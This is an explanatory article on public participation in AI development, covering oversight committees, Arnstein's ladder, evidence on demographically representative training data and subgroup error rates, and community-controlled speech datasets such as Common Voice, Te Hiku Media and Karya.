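# Public participation in AI development: oversight committees, community-sourced data and the evidence on what they achieve

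## What does it mean for the public to take part in building or governing an AI system?

Public participation in artificial intelligence (AI) means that people outside the organisation developing a system take part in decisions about it and have some chance of changing them. Developers and public bodies involve outsiders mainly by collecting training data from the people a system will serve, asking members of the public how a model should behave, and setting up review committees with outside members. The practice has roots in Scandinavia, where, in the early 1970s, trade unions and workplace researchers began designing computer systems with the workers who would use them. *Frameworks, Methods and Shared Tasks* (Magana Arango and Shilton) traces that history and reviews 95 recent AI projects that involve outsiders.

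Writers disagree about how much power "participation" implies. *Democratizing AI*, Gilman's policy brief from the research institute Data & Society, uses the word for arrangements that give affected people influence over a system's design and deployment, including decision-making power. *Facing the ambiguities of participation in data-driven projects* (Fassbender, Kuehnlein and Henderson, 2025) also counts people who only collect or process data for a project. Views of the purpose differ too. *The Participatory Turn in AI Design* (Delgado, Madaio and colleagues, 2023) separates an instrumental motive, that participation leads to better results, from a normative one, that it is right to include the people a system may affect. Someone with the instrumental view needs evidence of results to support a citizens' panel, while someone with the normative view can support one even if it does not reduce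 a system's error rate.

### How a model comes about, and where outsiders can enter

An image classifier sorts pictures into categories, such as photographs of skin that a doctor should see and those that need no follow-up. Somebody first decides that the classifier is worth building and what it should predict. The team collects thousands of photographs, and people label each one with the right category. During training, the computer runs a photograph through the model, compares the output with the label, and adjusts the model's internal numbers to reduce the error. It repeats this many times. The team then tests the model on photographs it held back from training, and a hospital or company decides whether to use it. Testers may also compare error rates between groups of patients. The difference between two groups' error rates is called the subgroup gap.

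A language model, the kind of system behind chatbots, is first trained on a huge body of text, much of it scraped from the web. It learns to predict the next fragment of text through the same cycle of output, comparison and adjustment. The resulting model can continue a passage but makes a poor assistant, so the developer fine-tunes it, which means training it further on a smaller set of data to change how it behaves. Part of that data usually comes from raters, people who score or rank a model's answers. The developer uses records of which answers they preferred, called preference data, to steer the model towards similar answers. Some developers also write a list of principles, called a constitution, and have a model judge answers against it during training. The developer then tests, releases and monitors the model.

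Members of the public can take part in choosing the problem, in providing training data and preference data, in writing rules, and in testing, deployment and later review. Magana Arango and Shilton give cases for many of these. In WeBuildAI, researchers and the charity 412 Food Rescue worked out what a program for matching food donations to recipients should achieve. Participants scored how much weight the program should give each factor, and later looked at visualisations of several models and picked the one closest to their own beliefs. Communities gathered data for machine translation of African languages, and first responders labelled social media posts about Hurricane Dorian and checked a classifier's accuracy in real time. At the Defcon security conference in 2023, the US government invited security experts and other participants to provoke errors in language models. Wikipedia's volunteer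 communities worked with engineers to fit automated moderation to their own needs. For written rules, the company Anthropic asked members of the public for principles in its Collective Constitutional AI experiment.

An oversight body, which is a standing committee that examines an organisation's AI decisions, usually does the reviewing. The organisation must carry out its conclusions if the committee's powers are binding, but may ignore them if those powers are advisory. Many of these committees are multi-stakeholder bodies, whose members come from groups such as companies, government, civil society and affected people. A citizens' jury is a small, temporary group of ordinary people, usually chosen by lot, who hear evidence, discuss it and make recommendations.

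### Arnstein's ladder

Taking part at any of these points can give the public a great deal of power or none. The classic account of this difference is Arnstein's *A Ladder of Citizen Participation* (1969). Arnstein had advised the US government on Model Cities, a federal programme for rebuilding poor neighbourhoods, and described many residents' committees that had nothing to decide.

Arnstein's ladder has eight rungs, ordered by how much citizens determine the result. On the bottom two, manipulation and therapy, officials use meetings to engineer support or to "cure" the participants. Arnstein called the next three (informing, consultation and placation) tokenism. People may receive information or give their views, and under placation they may sit on a board and advise, but officials keep the right to decide. Citizens hold real power only on the top three rungs. Under partnership they negotiate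 with officials and share decisions, under delegated power they have the dominant say over a plan, and under citizen control they run the programme.

The example of partnership came from Philadelphia, where the city called community leaders to a hasty meeting and asked them to endorse a funding application of more than 400 pages. The leaders threatened to protest unless the city gave them time to propose changes. Residents then replaced the section on their own role, and the city sent their version to Washington word for word. They gained five of eleven seats on the policy committee, more than $20,000 a month for their organisation, and the right to delay any plan until they and the city settled their differences. Federal law still left the final veto with the city council.

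An invented example shows what the rungs mean for AI. A city wants to buy a tool that gives each benefit claim a risk score, so that staff can investigate the high scorers before paying. If the city only informs residents, it signs the contract, publishes a leaflet on how the tool works and explains how to appeal. A claimant who objects that the tool treats irregular income as a sign of fraud gets a polite reply, but the contract is already signed. If the city consults residents, it holds a hearing before signing, and the claimant can raise the objection there. Officials may have the supplier remove irregular income from the score, or they may record the objection and sign anyway. If residents have a veto, the city cannot sign until a panel of claimants agrees. The panel can make the change a condition of its approval or reject the tool.

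A veto is of little use to a panel that does not understand what it is approving. Arnstein thought partnership worked best when citizens answered to an organised community, could pay their leaders, and could hire and fire their own technicians. For AI, *Co-Producing AI* (Mushkani, Berard and colleagues, 2025) proposes community veto rights throughout development, based on four workshops in Montréal with researchers, industry practitioners and civil-society advocates. One participant said monthly check-ins would last only if the budget covered childcare and travel.

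Arnstein acknowledged that the ladder is a simplification. Neither citizens nor officials are a uniform group, and in practice there might be 150 rungs with less distinct boundaries. The ladder also ranks participation by power and doesn't measure the quality of the outcome, so a panel with a veto could still block a useful tool. Delgado and colleagues reduce the scale to four modes (consult, include, collaborate and own) and say that ownership need not be the right goal for every project.

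### Being in the data and having a say

Community-sourced data, which members of a community knowingly contribute for training or testing, is hard to place on the ladder because a person can supply a thousand voice recordings and have no say in what the developer builds with them. Fassbender and colleagues looked at this split between contributing and governing in 27 data-driven projects, not all of them AI. In 21, participation concerned acquiring data. In one, Fatal Encounters, contributors sent in records of killings by US police but had no part in governing the project, which a single journalist ran. MIDATA, a health data cooperative, lets its participants decide on requests for access to the data. Some other health collections reused existing patient records, and in two of them organisers involved patients in decisions about data sharing to compensate for missing consent.

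Contributing data and sitting on an oversight committee may both do good. More varied data could lower a model's error rate for people who never attended a meeting, while committee members could change a policy without changing the model.

### From input to outcome

Showing that participation made an AI system better for people requires separate evidence for each of four steps: people gave input, the input changed a decision, the decision changed the system, and the changed system affected people.

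For input, that means a record of who took part, how the organisers chose them and what they said. If the organisers claim to have heard a whole city, they need a representative sample, meaning a group that matches the population on stated traits such as age, sex, income and region. The record should also show what options people knew about. Arnstein described repeated surveys in which poor mothers asked for small playgrounds. Most did not know what else was possible, and might have ranked playgrounds lower if they had known free health insurance was an option.

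It is harder to show that public input changed a decision. Good evidence would be a draft from before the consultation, the final version, and an explanation linking the changes to what people said. Philadelphia's application comes close because it included text written by residents. A developer's statement that feedback "informed" the design is much weaker evidence, because the developer might have made the same choice anyway. In *Voices in the Loop*, an atlas of participatory AI projects, Mushkani (2026) uses the term "decision influence" for signs that input changed decisions, and notes that sources tend to describe it in narrative form, which makes it difficult to verify.

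Engineers can test whether a decision changed the system. Suppose the invented city agrees to stop counting irregular income against claimants. An engineer can run the same thousand past claims through the old and new versions and see which scores changed. This check matters because the new version may infer irregular income from another field, such as occupation, and keep flagging the same people. For a language model, the nearest equivalent is to train two versions that differ only in the public's data or rules, and ask both the same questions.

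The last link is public-interest outcomes, which are effects on people outside the organisation, such as fewer errors, less harm, fairer treatment or better-justified decisions. The city could count wrongly delayed payments and successful appeals. A fall in these numbers after the change would be weak evidence by itself, because the city might have hired more caseworkers in the same month. Introducing the new version at some offices before others, ideally in random order, would give a fair comparison.

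Gilman cites evidence from fields such as anti-poverty programmes and environmental policy that well-run participation helps avert harm, but warns that badly designed participation can backfire. Whether this applies to AI is less clear. Magana Arango and Shilton call the relationship between participation and the trustworthiness of AI systems "complex and unproven".

### What inventories of real projects show

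Mushkani compiled 131 projects from public documents available by early 2026. The collection draws on the 95 projects in Magana Arango and Shilton's review, so the two are not independent evidence. A project can appear at more than one stage.

| Stage with documented participation | Projects | Share of 131 |
|---|---|---|
| Problem formulation | 85 | 65% |
| Governance | 72 | 55% |
| Evaluation | 57 | 44% |
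| Data collection | 37 | 28% |
| Deployment | 33 | 25% |
| Design | 24 | 18% |
| Model training | 16 | 12% |
| Model development | 9 | 7% |

Other reviews also find that outsiders rarely influence the model itself. Delgado and colleagues examined 80 research papers that reported participatory methods in AI design. Participants could shape the user interface in all 80, but could influence the type of model, its features, its objective or its decision thresholds in only 8. *Participatory AI* (2025) describes a manufacturing project in which the researchers alone chose the technical methods, and an agricultural one in which farmers had no input into the model's architecture or its synthetic training data. In an education project, though, students' annotations directly shaped how the model was specialised, which suggests that outsiders can take part in data work more easily than in model design.

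The evidence conflicts on how often the public helps choose the problem an AI system will address. Mushkani found participation at that stage in 85 of 131 projects, but Delgado and colleagues found only 8 of 80 that involved people in shaping the system's scope and purpose, and none that let them rule out AI. How each study selected its projects probably explains much of the gap. Mushkani included only projects for which public documents showed a way for affected people or frontline workers to influence decisions, and counted governance initiatives such as public registers of algorithms. Delgado and colleagues searched academic papers about designing AI systems, where the decision to use AI had already been made. Mushkani also warns against reading the atlas as a census. The searches ran mainly in English and German, and North America and Europe account for 65 of the 131 records.

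The atlas also can't be used to determine how often participation changes anything. It includes only projects with a documented mechanism for influence, and Mushkani does not count how many had a decision demonstrably changed by participants' input. Of the 131 records, 98 have the top evidence grade, but the grade rates the documentation, not whether participants got what they wanted. Participants in the research papers seem to have had few opportunities for influence. Delgado and colleagues found 68 projects in which researchers elicited preferences or values, through methods such as surveys, interviews and role-play, and 57 of these engaged people only once.

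*RelAItionship Building* (Kim, Balloli and colleagues, 2025) reviews recruitment in 37 projects and includes interviews with five researchers. Projects could recruit more than one group of people. Twenty-four recruited those who would use the system's output and 23 those who created or labelled data, but only 14 recruited people about whom the system would make decisions. In the invented city, that would mean hearing from caseworkers more often than from claimants. Researchers started the recruitment in 24 projects and participants in 5. Projects usually recruited through organisations such as charities and advocacy groups, and all five interviewees relied heavily on personal networks. One interviewee left out a whole group because the logistics, including ethics approval, might have added years to the study, and later regretted it. Only 17 of the 37 projects documented how they had recruited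 every group involved, so an outside reader cannot fully check even the input link for the other 20.

Three of the five researchers interviewed said that tools they had built for nonprofit partners were no longer in use after the handover, because the researchers had moved on or the nonprofit had changed how it collected data. The sample is too small to show how often this happens, and Kim and colleagues drew it from their own networks and did not interview the community groups. Some partners did gain funding, better data collection or a stronger standing with government. One nonprofit centre chose not to use the algorithm in its daily work but still benefited from the research behind it.

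## Does demographically representative data make a system fairer?

Collecting training data from a wider range of people can lower a system's error rate for groups that earlier data left out. But the benefit ranges from large to none, and extra data does not help if the model is trained to predict the wrong thing. Much of the evidence comes from image classifiers, whose answers testers can check against a known result, such as a biopsy.

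A representative dataset is different from a balanced one. If 10% of a hospital's patients have dark skin, a representative set of 1,000 photographs includes 100 of dark skin, while a balanced set includes 500.

### Why models make more mistakes on rare groups

Training lowers a model's average error over all its examples, so a small group has little influence on the result. In a hypothetical set of 10,000 skin photographs, 400 show dark skin. A change to the model that cuts the error rate on the other 9,600 by one percentage point lowers the average error even if it raises the error rate on the 400 by 20 points. The model also has fewer examples of features that look different in the small group. It can learn the outline of a melanoma from all 10,000 photographs, but only 400 show how redness looks on dark skin.

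The developer may not notice the problem. If photographs of dark skin also make up 4% of the test set, a 30% error rate on them adds only 1.2 percentage points to the overall error rate.

### How far more data can help

Rolf, Worledge and colleagues (2021), in *Representation Matters*, proposed a formula for how a group's error depends on the make-up of the training data. For any one group:

error ≈ σ²/m^p + τ²/N^q + δ

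Here m is the number of training examples from the group and N is the number from all groups. The exponents p and q set how quickly the error falls as the data grows. A large σ² means accuracy for the group depends heavily on examples from that group, and a large τ² means examples from any group improve it. The floor, δ, is the error that remains however much data the developer collects. Each group has its own σ, τ and δ. If group membership makes no difference to the prediction, σ is zero and it does not matter whose data the developer adds.

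To apply this to the skin photographs, suppose p and q are both 0.5, so the first two terms shrink with the square root of the number of photographs. Let σ² be 2, τ² be 3 and δ be 0.04 for both groups. All these values are invented. For patients with dark skin, the error is 2/√400 + 3/√10,000 + 0.04, which is 0.10 + 0.03 + 0.04, or 17%.

| Invented training set | Error, dark skin | Error, light skin | Gap |
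|---|---|---|---|
| 400 dark, 9,600 light | 17.0% | 9.0% | 8 points |
| Add 1,200 light | 16.8% | 8.8% | 8 points |
| Add 1,200 dark instead | 11.8% | 8.9% | 3 points |

Another 1,200 photographs of dark skin would help less, reducing that group's error from 11.8% to 10.5%. If the clinic's cameras underexposed dark skin, so that the floor for those patients was 12% instead of 4%, their error with 1,600 photographs would be about 20%. No number of similar photographs would bring it below 12%, but better cameras might.

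Under this formula, matching the population's proportions usually does not minimize even the average error over everyone. If the groups differ only in size, the best training set gives small groups more than their population share, because each extra example reduces error more for a group that has few. With p at 0.5, a group that makes up 10% of the population should supply about 19% of the data. A developer who cannot collect more data can give a small group's existing examples extra weight during training. Rolf and colleagues found that this helped most when the group was very scarce, and that it helped less than collecting a better mix to begin with.

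The formula is more useful for describing broad trends than for deciding what data to collect. Rolf and colleagues used small pilot samples of book reviews to estimate the best split between two genres for a new training set of 40,000 reviews. Over ten repeats, the recommended share for one genre ranged from almost zero to 82%.

### Controlled experiments with medical images

Rolf and colleagues also trained a model to tell malignant skin lesions from benign ones. They kept the training set at about 4,100 images and varied the share that came from patients aged 55 or over. Overall performance deteriorated sharply once that share fell below 20%. In the fitted formula, images of younger patients barely improved accuracy on older ones, though images of both groups improved accuracy on younger patients. The estimated exponent for older patients was 0.20, so halving the model's error on them would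 take 32 times as many images.

Some extra data made the model less accurate. A study called SONIC supplied 7,401 of the 16,965 available training images, and all of SONIC's images showed benign lesions. Rolf and colleagues measured accuracy by AUROC, the chance that the model ranks a randomly chosen malignant lesion above a randomly chosen benign one (0.5 is guessing and 1 is perfect). Leaving SONIC out raised the AUROC from 0.890 to 0.905 on patients from the other studies.

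*Equity and Generalizability of Artificial Intelligence for Skin-Lesion Diagnosis*, which pools results from many studies, reports that AUROC is on average 0.07 lower for darker skin. It attributes the gap to unbalanced training data, but measuring a gap in finished models cannot show what caused it. An experiment by Daneshjou and colleagues gives better evidence about the cause. According to *Dermoscopy at an Inflection Point*, a review of skin-imaging methods, they tested dermatology models on a diverse set of images with confirmed diagnoses and found lower performance on darker skin. The gap narrowed after they fine-tuned the models with targeted data. The review *Algorithmic Bias in AI-Based Diagnostic Models* notes that their image set is small. It also questions the Fitzpatrick scale, the six-step skin classification used in many such studies, because it was not designed as a general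 measure of skin tone.

*When does Subgroup Balance Matter?* (Alloula, Jones and colleagues, 2025) is the most direct test of whether a group needs its own data, and its results are mixed. The study fine-tuned models that had already learned from a random mix of cases. Each model was fine-tuned on 11 datasets of the same size, in which one group's share rose from 0% to 100% in steps of ten points. The tasks included spotting fluid around the lungs in chest X-rays, classifying skin lesions and flagging toxic online comments.

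On the chest X-rays, the model did equally well on older patients whether its fine-tuning data contained only older patients or none. On the skin images, it was almost 10% less accurate on pictures from one source collection if its fine-tuning data included none from that collection. Differences between collections may reflect the camera or the clinic as much as the patient. Because every model was first trained on a random mix of data, the X-ray result doesn't show that a developer could leave older patients out altogether.

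The usual rules of thumb for choosing whose data to collect also failed. Patients with support devices, such as tubes, made up less than 20% of the original X-ray data, yet gained nothing from a larger share. Groups on which the model did badly at the start did not reliably gain either. Alloula and colleagues propose that whether a group benefits depends on how the model encodes images as long lists of numbers. If the lists for two groups overlap, what the model learns from one group carries over to the other, but if they form separate clusters, the model needs examples from each. They proved a limited version of this, for the case in which fine-tuning changes only the network's last layer. Across their datasets, they also found that separation correlated with how sensitive the model's performance was to each group's share of the data. A developer could measure the separation before paying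 for new data.

### When the label is wrong

In all these experiments, the label roughly matched what the developer wanted to know. In *Dissecting racial bias in an algorithm*, Obermeyer, Powers and colleagues (2019) studied an exception, a commercial program that US health systems used to score patients and pick out those who needed extra care. The program predicted how much each patient's care would cost, on the assumption that sicker people cost more. But the health system spends less on Black patients than on white patients with the same level of need, partly because Black patients have worse access to care. Black patients were therefore considerably sicker than white patients with the same score.

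*Dissecting racial bias in an algorithm* estimates that correcting the disparity would raise the share of Black patients among those receiving extra help from 17.7% to 46.5%. Adding more records from Black patients would not have corrected it, because each new record would have included the same misleading cost figure. An ordinary accuracy test could have missed the problem, because a model can predict costs equally well for both groups and still underestimate illness in one.

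The developer has to change what the model predicts, for instance from spending to a measure of illness. Patients can ask for this change only if they have a say in what the system is for. This is a reason to involve them before anyone collects data.

### Gender Shades and what the companies did next

The best-known evidence of a subgroup gap comes from commercial face analysis. In *Gender Shades*, Buolamwini and Gebru (2018) tested programs from Microsoft, IBM and the Chinese company Face++ that classified faces as male or female. Existing test sets were poorly suited because lighter-skinned people made up 79.6% of one and 86.2% of another, so Buolamwini and Gebru built a new one from the official portraits of 1,270 members of parliament in Rwanda, Senegal, South Africa, Iceland, Finland and Sweden. A dermatologist assigned each person a skin type.

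Overall accuracy looked respectable, at 88% to 94%, but the table shows that error rates in 2017 differed greatly between groups. The last column gives the gap in error rates between the best-served and worst-served groups when Raji and Buolamwini repeated the test in August 2018 for *Actionable Auditing* (2019).

| Company | Darker-skinned women | Darker-skinned men | Lighter-skinned women | Lighter-skinned men | Largest gap, 2018 |
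|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Microsoft | 20.8% | 6.0% | 1.7% | 0.0% | 1.5 points |
| Face++ | 34.5% | 0.7% | 6.0% | 0.8% | 3.6 points |
| IBM | 34.7% | 12.0% | 7.1% | 0.3% | 16.7 points |

To check whether poor photographs from some parliaments explained the 2017 result, Buolamwini and Gebru looked at the South African portraits, which were consistent in pose and lighting and included many people with lighter skin and many with darker skin. The pattern held, and every error Microsoft's program made on those portraits was on a darker-skinned woman. They could not establish the cause because the companies did not disclose their training data.

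All three companies released new versions within about seven months of receiving the results. Error rates for darker-skinned women fell by 17.7 to 30.4 percentage points, and overall accuracy improved. Raji and Buolamwini also tested Amazon and Kairos, which the original audit had not named. Neither misclassified any lighter-skinned men, but Amazon misclassified 31.4% of darker-skinned women and Kairos misclassified 22.5%. Publicity probably pushed the named companies to act, although there are no measurements of Amazon and Kairos from the year before for comparison.

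The follow-up is weaker evidence about the effect of training data. IBM and Microsoft implied that more varied data was responsible for the improvement, but neither published enough about its data or its other changes for outsiders to check. The companies may also have tuned their programs to this kind of portrait. Their own figures need careful reading too. IBM reported an error rate of 3.5% for darker-skinned women on its replica of the test, but it counted only the answers in which its program had at least 99% confidence. The outside audit found an error rate of 17%.

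### What later tests of face recognition found

Classifying a face as male or female is a different task from recognising whose face it is. The US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), a government measurement laboratory, tested recognition in 2019 by running 189 algorithms on 18.27 million photographs of 8.49 million people (Grother, Ngan and Hanaoka, 2019, *Face Recognition Vendor Test (FRVT) Part 3*). NIST counted false negatives, in which an algorithm fails to match two photographs of the same person, and false positives, in which it matches photographs of two different people.

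False negative rates usually differed between groups by a factor of less than three, while false positive rates often differed by a factor of 10 to more than 100. With good-quality photographs, false positive rates were highest for people from East Asia and from West and East Africa, and lowest for Eastern Europeans. However, several algorithms developed in China had low false positive rates on East Asian faces. That fits the idea that training data matters, though NIST tested finished products and did not vary their training. In searches of large databases, a few highly accurate algorithms had no detectable gap in false positives between groups.

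Some facial recognition programs still produce far more false positives for some groups than for others. NIST's *Context and Explanation of the Demographics Leaderboard* (2025) gives examples from programs that search a gallery of stored faces. In one, false positives were about 200 times as common for East Asian women as for European women. In another they were about 19 times as common for West African women, and in a third no group of women had more than three times the European rate. Group sizes in the gallery explain part of this, since a larger group contains more people who could be mistaken for the person being searched. But the gallery held only about 3.4 times as many East Asian women as Eastern European women, which seems far too few to explain a 200-fold difference. It held fewer West African women than Eastern European women, so group size doesn't seem to explain the 19-fold difference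 either.

The Federation of American Scientists' *Face Recognition Performance, Bias, and the Limits of Technical Fixes* counts at least nine documented wrongful arrests in the United States by March 2026 that involved a mistaken face recognition match. Police held Porcha Woodruff, who was eight months pregnant, for 11 hours over a carjacking, although surveillance footage showed that the suspect was not pregnant. Better training might have prevented the mistaken match, but not the failure to check the footage.

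### How developers obtained diverse faces

Some developers responded to *Gender Shades* by gathering more varied faces without asking the people concerned. IBM, for example, built its Diversity in Faces dataset from photographs on Flickr. The photographs had Creative Commons licences, which permit reuse, but the people who uploaded them had no way to agree to their use in a face recognition dataset.

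*Fair human-centric image dataset for ethical AI benchmarking* (Xiang, Andrews and colleagues, 2025) reviewed 27 image datasets that researchers had used to test fairness. Most came from the web, and only four came with any mention of consent. Their creators had withdrawn seven, usually without giving a reason, but altered copies of withdrawn datasets can keep circulating. Datasets scraped from the web have also contained derogatory labels and images of child sexual abuse.

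Consent matters particularly for groups that the police already watch closely. Buolamwini and Gebru cite an investigation of 100 US police departments, which found that officers were more likely to stop African Americans and run face recognition searches on them. Adding more photographs of such a group may reduce false matches, but it may also make surveilling them more effective. Rolf and colleagues warn that targeted data collection can burden people with surveillance or bypass their consent.

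### FHIBE, a dataset built on consent

Xiang and colleagues at Sony AI set out to show that a diverse image dataset doesn't require web scraping. Their Fair Human-Centric Image Benchmark (FHIBE), published in *Nature* in November 2025, contains 10,318 images of 1,981 adults from 81 countries and areas. About 45% of the images come from Africa, 41% from Asia and Oceania, and 4% from Europe, so the dataset is diverse but doesn't mirror the world's population.

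Sony hired three data vendors, who recruited people online. Contributors had to pass a short English test to show that they could understand the forms, then sign a consent form that explained how others would use their images and biometric data. Anyone else who posed in the picture had to sign too. To reduce pressure on contributors, Sony barred the vendors from offering referral bonuses and from helping people through the sign-up. Contributors described their own age, pronouns and ancestry, so nobody had to guess these from a face. The median payment was 12 times the local minimum wage. Sony used an image generator to paint over strangers and number plates in the background, and staff checked the results.

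Contributors can withdraw at any time and keep their payment. If they do, Sony removes their image and tries to replace it with one of someone with similar pronouns, age and ancestry. Removing an image from the public dataset does not by itself delete copies that researchers have already downloaded. Contributors also have no say in which developers use the images, a power that communities try to keep when they own their data.

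Sony bought 28,703 images for nearly $308,500 and rejected almost two-thirds of them, including 5,855 because of faulty consent or copyright forms. Quality checks, legal work and the data platform cost about $450,000 more, bringing the total to roughly $74 per published image, without counting the time of the 25 researchers, engineers and managers who worked on the project. Even at the purchase cost alone, about $30 per published image, a training set of a million images would cost $30 million.

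Paying people well also attracted fraud. Sony removed 3,848 images because it suspected that the people who submitted them were not the people pictured. The removed images were more likely to show older people, people with lighter skin and people of European, American or Oceanian ancestry. Vendors paid more for groups that were hard to recruit, and the minimum-wage rule raised pay in richer countries, so contributors had a financial reason to submit other people's pictures as their own. Staff later checked 400 of the remaining people, found images of 14 of them online and removed those 14. They estimated that 3.5% of the whole dataset was suspicious, so some of the people pictured may not have consented even though there are consent forms on file for them.

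### What the tests on FHIBE found

Xiang and colleagues used FHIBE to test existing models on eight narrow tasks: finding people, finding faces, locating joints, outlining bodies, outlining facial features, checking whether two photographs showed the same person, reconstructing faces and sharpening blurred ones. The models more often did best on people aged 18 to 29, people with lighter skin and people of Asian ancestry. They more often did worst on people over 50, people with darker skin and people of African ancestry.

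Some individual models departed from this pattern. One face detector, RetinaFace, did worst on a group of men of African ancestry (more exactly, people who use he/him pronouns). Another, MTCNN, did best on a group of women of African ancestry and worst on a group of men of European ancestry. Testing one model therefore gives little information about how another will perform across groups.

A model's measured bias also depends on the test images. Models that detect people were more accurate for darker skin on FHIBE and for lighter skin on FACET, an older dataset. Pose explained much of the difference. One detector's skin-tone gap was no longer statistically significant in pictures showing most of the body. Many models scored higher on FHIBE than on scraped images, and FHIBE may make them look better than they are because its subjects tend to stand close to the camera and in the middle of the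 frame.

Xiang and colleagues also tested two general-purpose models: CLIP, which matches pictures with text, and BLIP-2, which answers questions about pictures. CLIP gave a gender-neutral label to 69% of people who use he/him but only 38% of those who use she/her, as if a man were the default person. It also linked people of African or Asian ancestry with rural settings. When asked why someone was likeable, BLIP-2 often gave answers such as "because she is a woman". When asked about a person's job, it sometimes answered "drug dealer" or "prostitute", and these answers varied with the person's ancestry and gender. When asked what crime a person had committed, it gave toxic answers more often for people with darker skin and for those of African or Asian ancestry. Both models are much older than those behind current chatbots, so the results may not apply to newer models.

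FHIBE is a test set. Xiang and colleagues trained no models from scratch, and 10,318 images would be far too few to train a modern image model. A developer who finds a gap between groups still has to change the training data, the model or the product, and then test again. The dataset's detailed labels can help the developer decide what to change. For example, models that compare two photographs were less accurate for people who use she/her, and the researchers traced this to the greater variety of their hairstyles. A developer could respond by making the model less sensitive to changes of hairstyle, which might not require more faces from any particular group.

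## Who controls training data that a community collects?

People who gave photographs to FHIBE can withdraw them but have no say in which developers use them. Some communities have tried to keep more control over the data they collect, especially recordings of their own languages. Their control depends largely on the licence, which sets the terms on which the rights holder lets others copy and use a dataset. An open licence lets anyone use the data without asking, while a restricted one lets the holder refuse some users or purposes.

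A speech recogniser, a program that turns speech into text, learns from recordings paired with transcripts, and many languages have hardly any. Kenya has over 60 languages, and *AfriVoices-KE* (Wanzare, Amol and colleagues, 2026) reports that more than 50 of them have no publicly available digital resources. Four well-known projects have tried to fill such gaps, and they divide the work and the control of the data differently.

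| | Common Voice | Masakhane | Te Hiku Media | Karya |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Who supplies the data | Volunteers | African researchers and other participants | Māori speakers | Low-income workers in India |
| Who checks it | Other volunteers | The project's own researchers | Te Hiku's language specialists | Paid validators |
| What contributors get | No pay | Authorship of research papers | A prize for one group, and tools in their language | Wages and a share of resale income |
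| Who sets the terms of use | Mozilla | The researchers | Te Hiku, as guardian | Karya |
| Who can refuse a use | Nobody | Nobody, once work is openly released | Te Hiku | Karya, unless the data is openly released |

### Common Voice

Mozilla, which makes the Firefox browser, started Common Voice in 2017 to collect speech recordings from volunteers. One volunteer adds a sentence to the website and another reads it aloud. Other volunteers listen and vote on whether the recording matches the text. Mozilla publishes the votes along with the recordings (*Common Voice*, 2019). It uses the CC0 licence, which gives up copyright as far as the law allows, so a company can build a commercial product from the recordings without paying or crediting anyone.

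The Common Voice collection grew from 1,368 hours in 19 languages to 33,815 hours in 137 languages by its 22nd version, according to *Quechua Speech Datasets in Common Voice* (2025). The hours are very unevenly spread. *Swivuriso* (Marivate, Olaleye and colleagues, 2025) lists only 9 hours, from 28 speakers, for six South African languages together. Checking can also fall far behind recording. *Bengali Common Voice Speech Dataset for Automatic Speech Recognition* (2022) describes 399 hours from 19,817 contributors, but other users had validated only 56 of those hours. A project that doesn't pay its contributors relies on publicity to recruit them. *Pashto Common Voice* (2026) credits a broadcast campaign with a roughly tenfold rise in volunteers, though the team ran no controlled comparison.

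Volunteers can ask Mozilla to open a collection for a new language, which gives them some influence over what Mozilla collects. But *Language technology practitioners as language managers* (2022) points out that crowdsourcing leaves the work of creating data to speakers who may already be marginalised, and who may disagree about whether their language should be included in language technology at all. Under CC0, whoever records first in effect decides for everyone, because the other speakers cannot take the data back.

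### Masakhane

Masakhane began in 2019 at the Deep Learning Indaba, an African machine-learning meeting. *Masakhane* (2020) describes it as an open-source research effort, run online across the continent, to build machine translation for African languages. Participants defined the research process together as they went along. *Participatory Research for Low-resourced Machine Translation* (2020) has authors from African universities and start-ups, Google Research and South Africa's parliament. The founding paper lists its contributors in random order after the symbol ∀ ("for all"), which stands for the whole community.

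According to *Power to the People?* (2022), Masakhane produced 46 benchmarks, covering translation from English into 39 African languages and from three languages into English. Later researchers can use these benchmarks as a standard comparison for their own systems. The count measures coverage, and a language can have a benchmark while its translations are still too poor to use. *Participatory AI* also credits Masakhane with making room for people without formal training to contribute to the science.

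Of the four projects, Masakhane gave contributors the most say over the research. Kim and colleagues count it among the few projects in which the roles of researcher and participant overlapped. Contributors no longer have that say once the work is published. *Power to the People?* warns that such data may mainly benefit organisations with enough computing power and other data to exploit it, which need not include any speakers of the languages.

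### Te Hiku Media

Te Hiku Media, a charitable broadcaster and technology organisation, belongs collectively to five iwi (Māori tribes) in the far north of New Zealand. It had a large archive of recordings of native speakers, but transcribing them by hand was slow. New Zealand's Ka Hao Fund paid for a project to automate the transcription, according to Indigenous Business Review's *Teaching the machines to speak*.

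Te Hiku first explained the project to elders and asked them to read phrases aloud at the station. This won the elders' support, but Te Hiku needed more recordings, so it opened the work to children, adults and people learning Māori as a second language. *Chicken-and-egg problem* (2022), a feature on the project, describes a competition with a $5,000 prize for the community group that submitted the most recordings. Te Hiku contacted groups including dance troupes and canoe-racing teams, and one educator recorded 4,000 phrases alone. NVIDIA's *Māori Speech AI Model Helps Preserve and Promote New Zealand Indigenous Language* puts the total at more than 2,500 people and 200,000 phrases. Te Hiku collected about 310 hours of speech with matching text in ten days.

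Mahelona and Jones (2020) report in *Indigenous ASR* that this was enough to build the first speech recogniser for Māori. It is harder to judge how good Te Hiku's tools have become, because Scoop (2024) reports a single accuracy figure of 92% for transcription, pronunciation feedback and speech synthesis together, with no earlier score for comparison.

Developers must ask Te Hiku for access to its data. Under the *Kaituhi Kaitiakitanga License*, Te Hiku is the kaitiaki, or guardian, of the data and grants access as it sees fit under Māori custom. The licence's stated reason for not publishing everything is that most Indigenous people may lack the resources to benefit from public data. According to The Spinoff, contributors keep ownership of their recordings, and the licence bans uses such as discrimination and surveillance.

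A 2024 arrangement over archive recordings that involved Te Hiku took a similar approach. RNZ (2024) reports that nobody could make money from access to the recordings or reuse them in any form the parties had not agreed to. The arrangement also provided for a review of how well the tools handled dialects and rarely used names. An open licence cannot accommodate such a review, because it does not require users to have any further contact with the speakers.

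### Karya

Karya, a nonprofit that grew out of Microsoft Research in 2021, pays people in India to produce data and sells the data to companies and researchers. TIME followed a project in which villagers read sentences about tuberculosis aloud in dialects of Kannada, a language of southern India. A health charity had ordered the recordings for an app that would answer questions about the disease. The villagers earned about $5 an hour, nearly 20 times the Indian minimum wage, and a 50% bonus once Karya confirmed their clips were accurate. Karya then offered the recordings to AI companies. The revenue from each sale goes to the villagers in proportion to the hours they worked.

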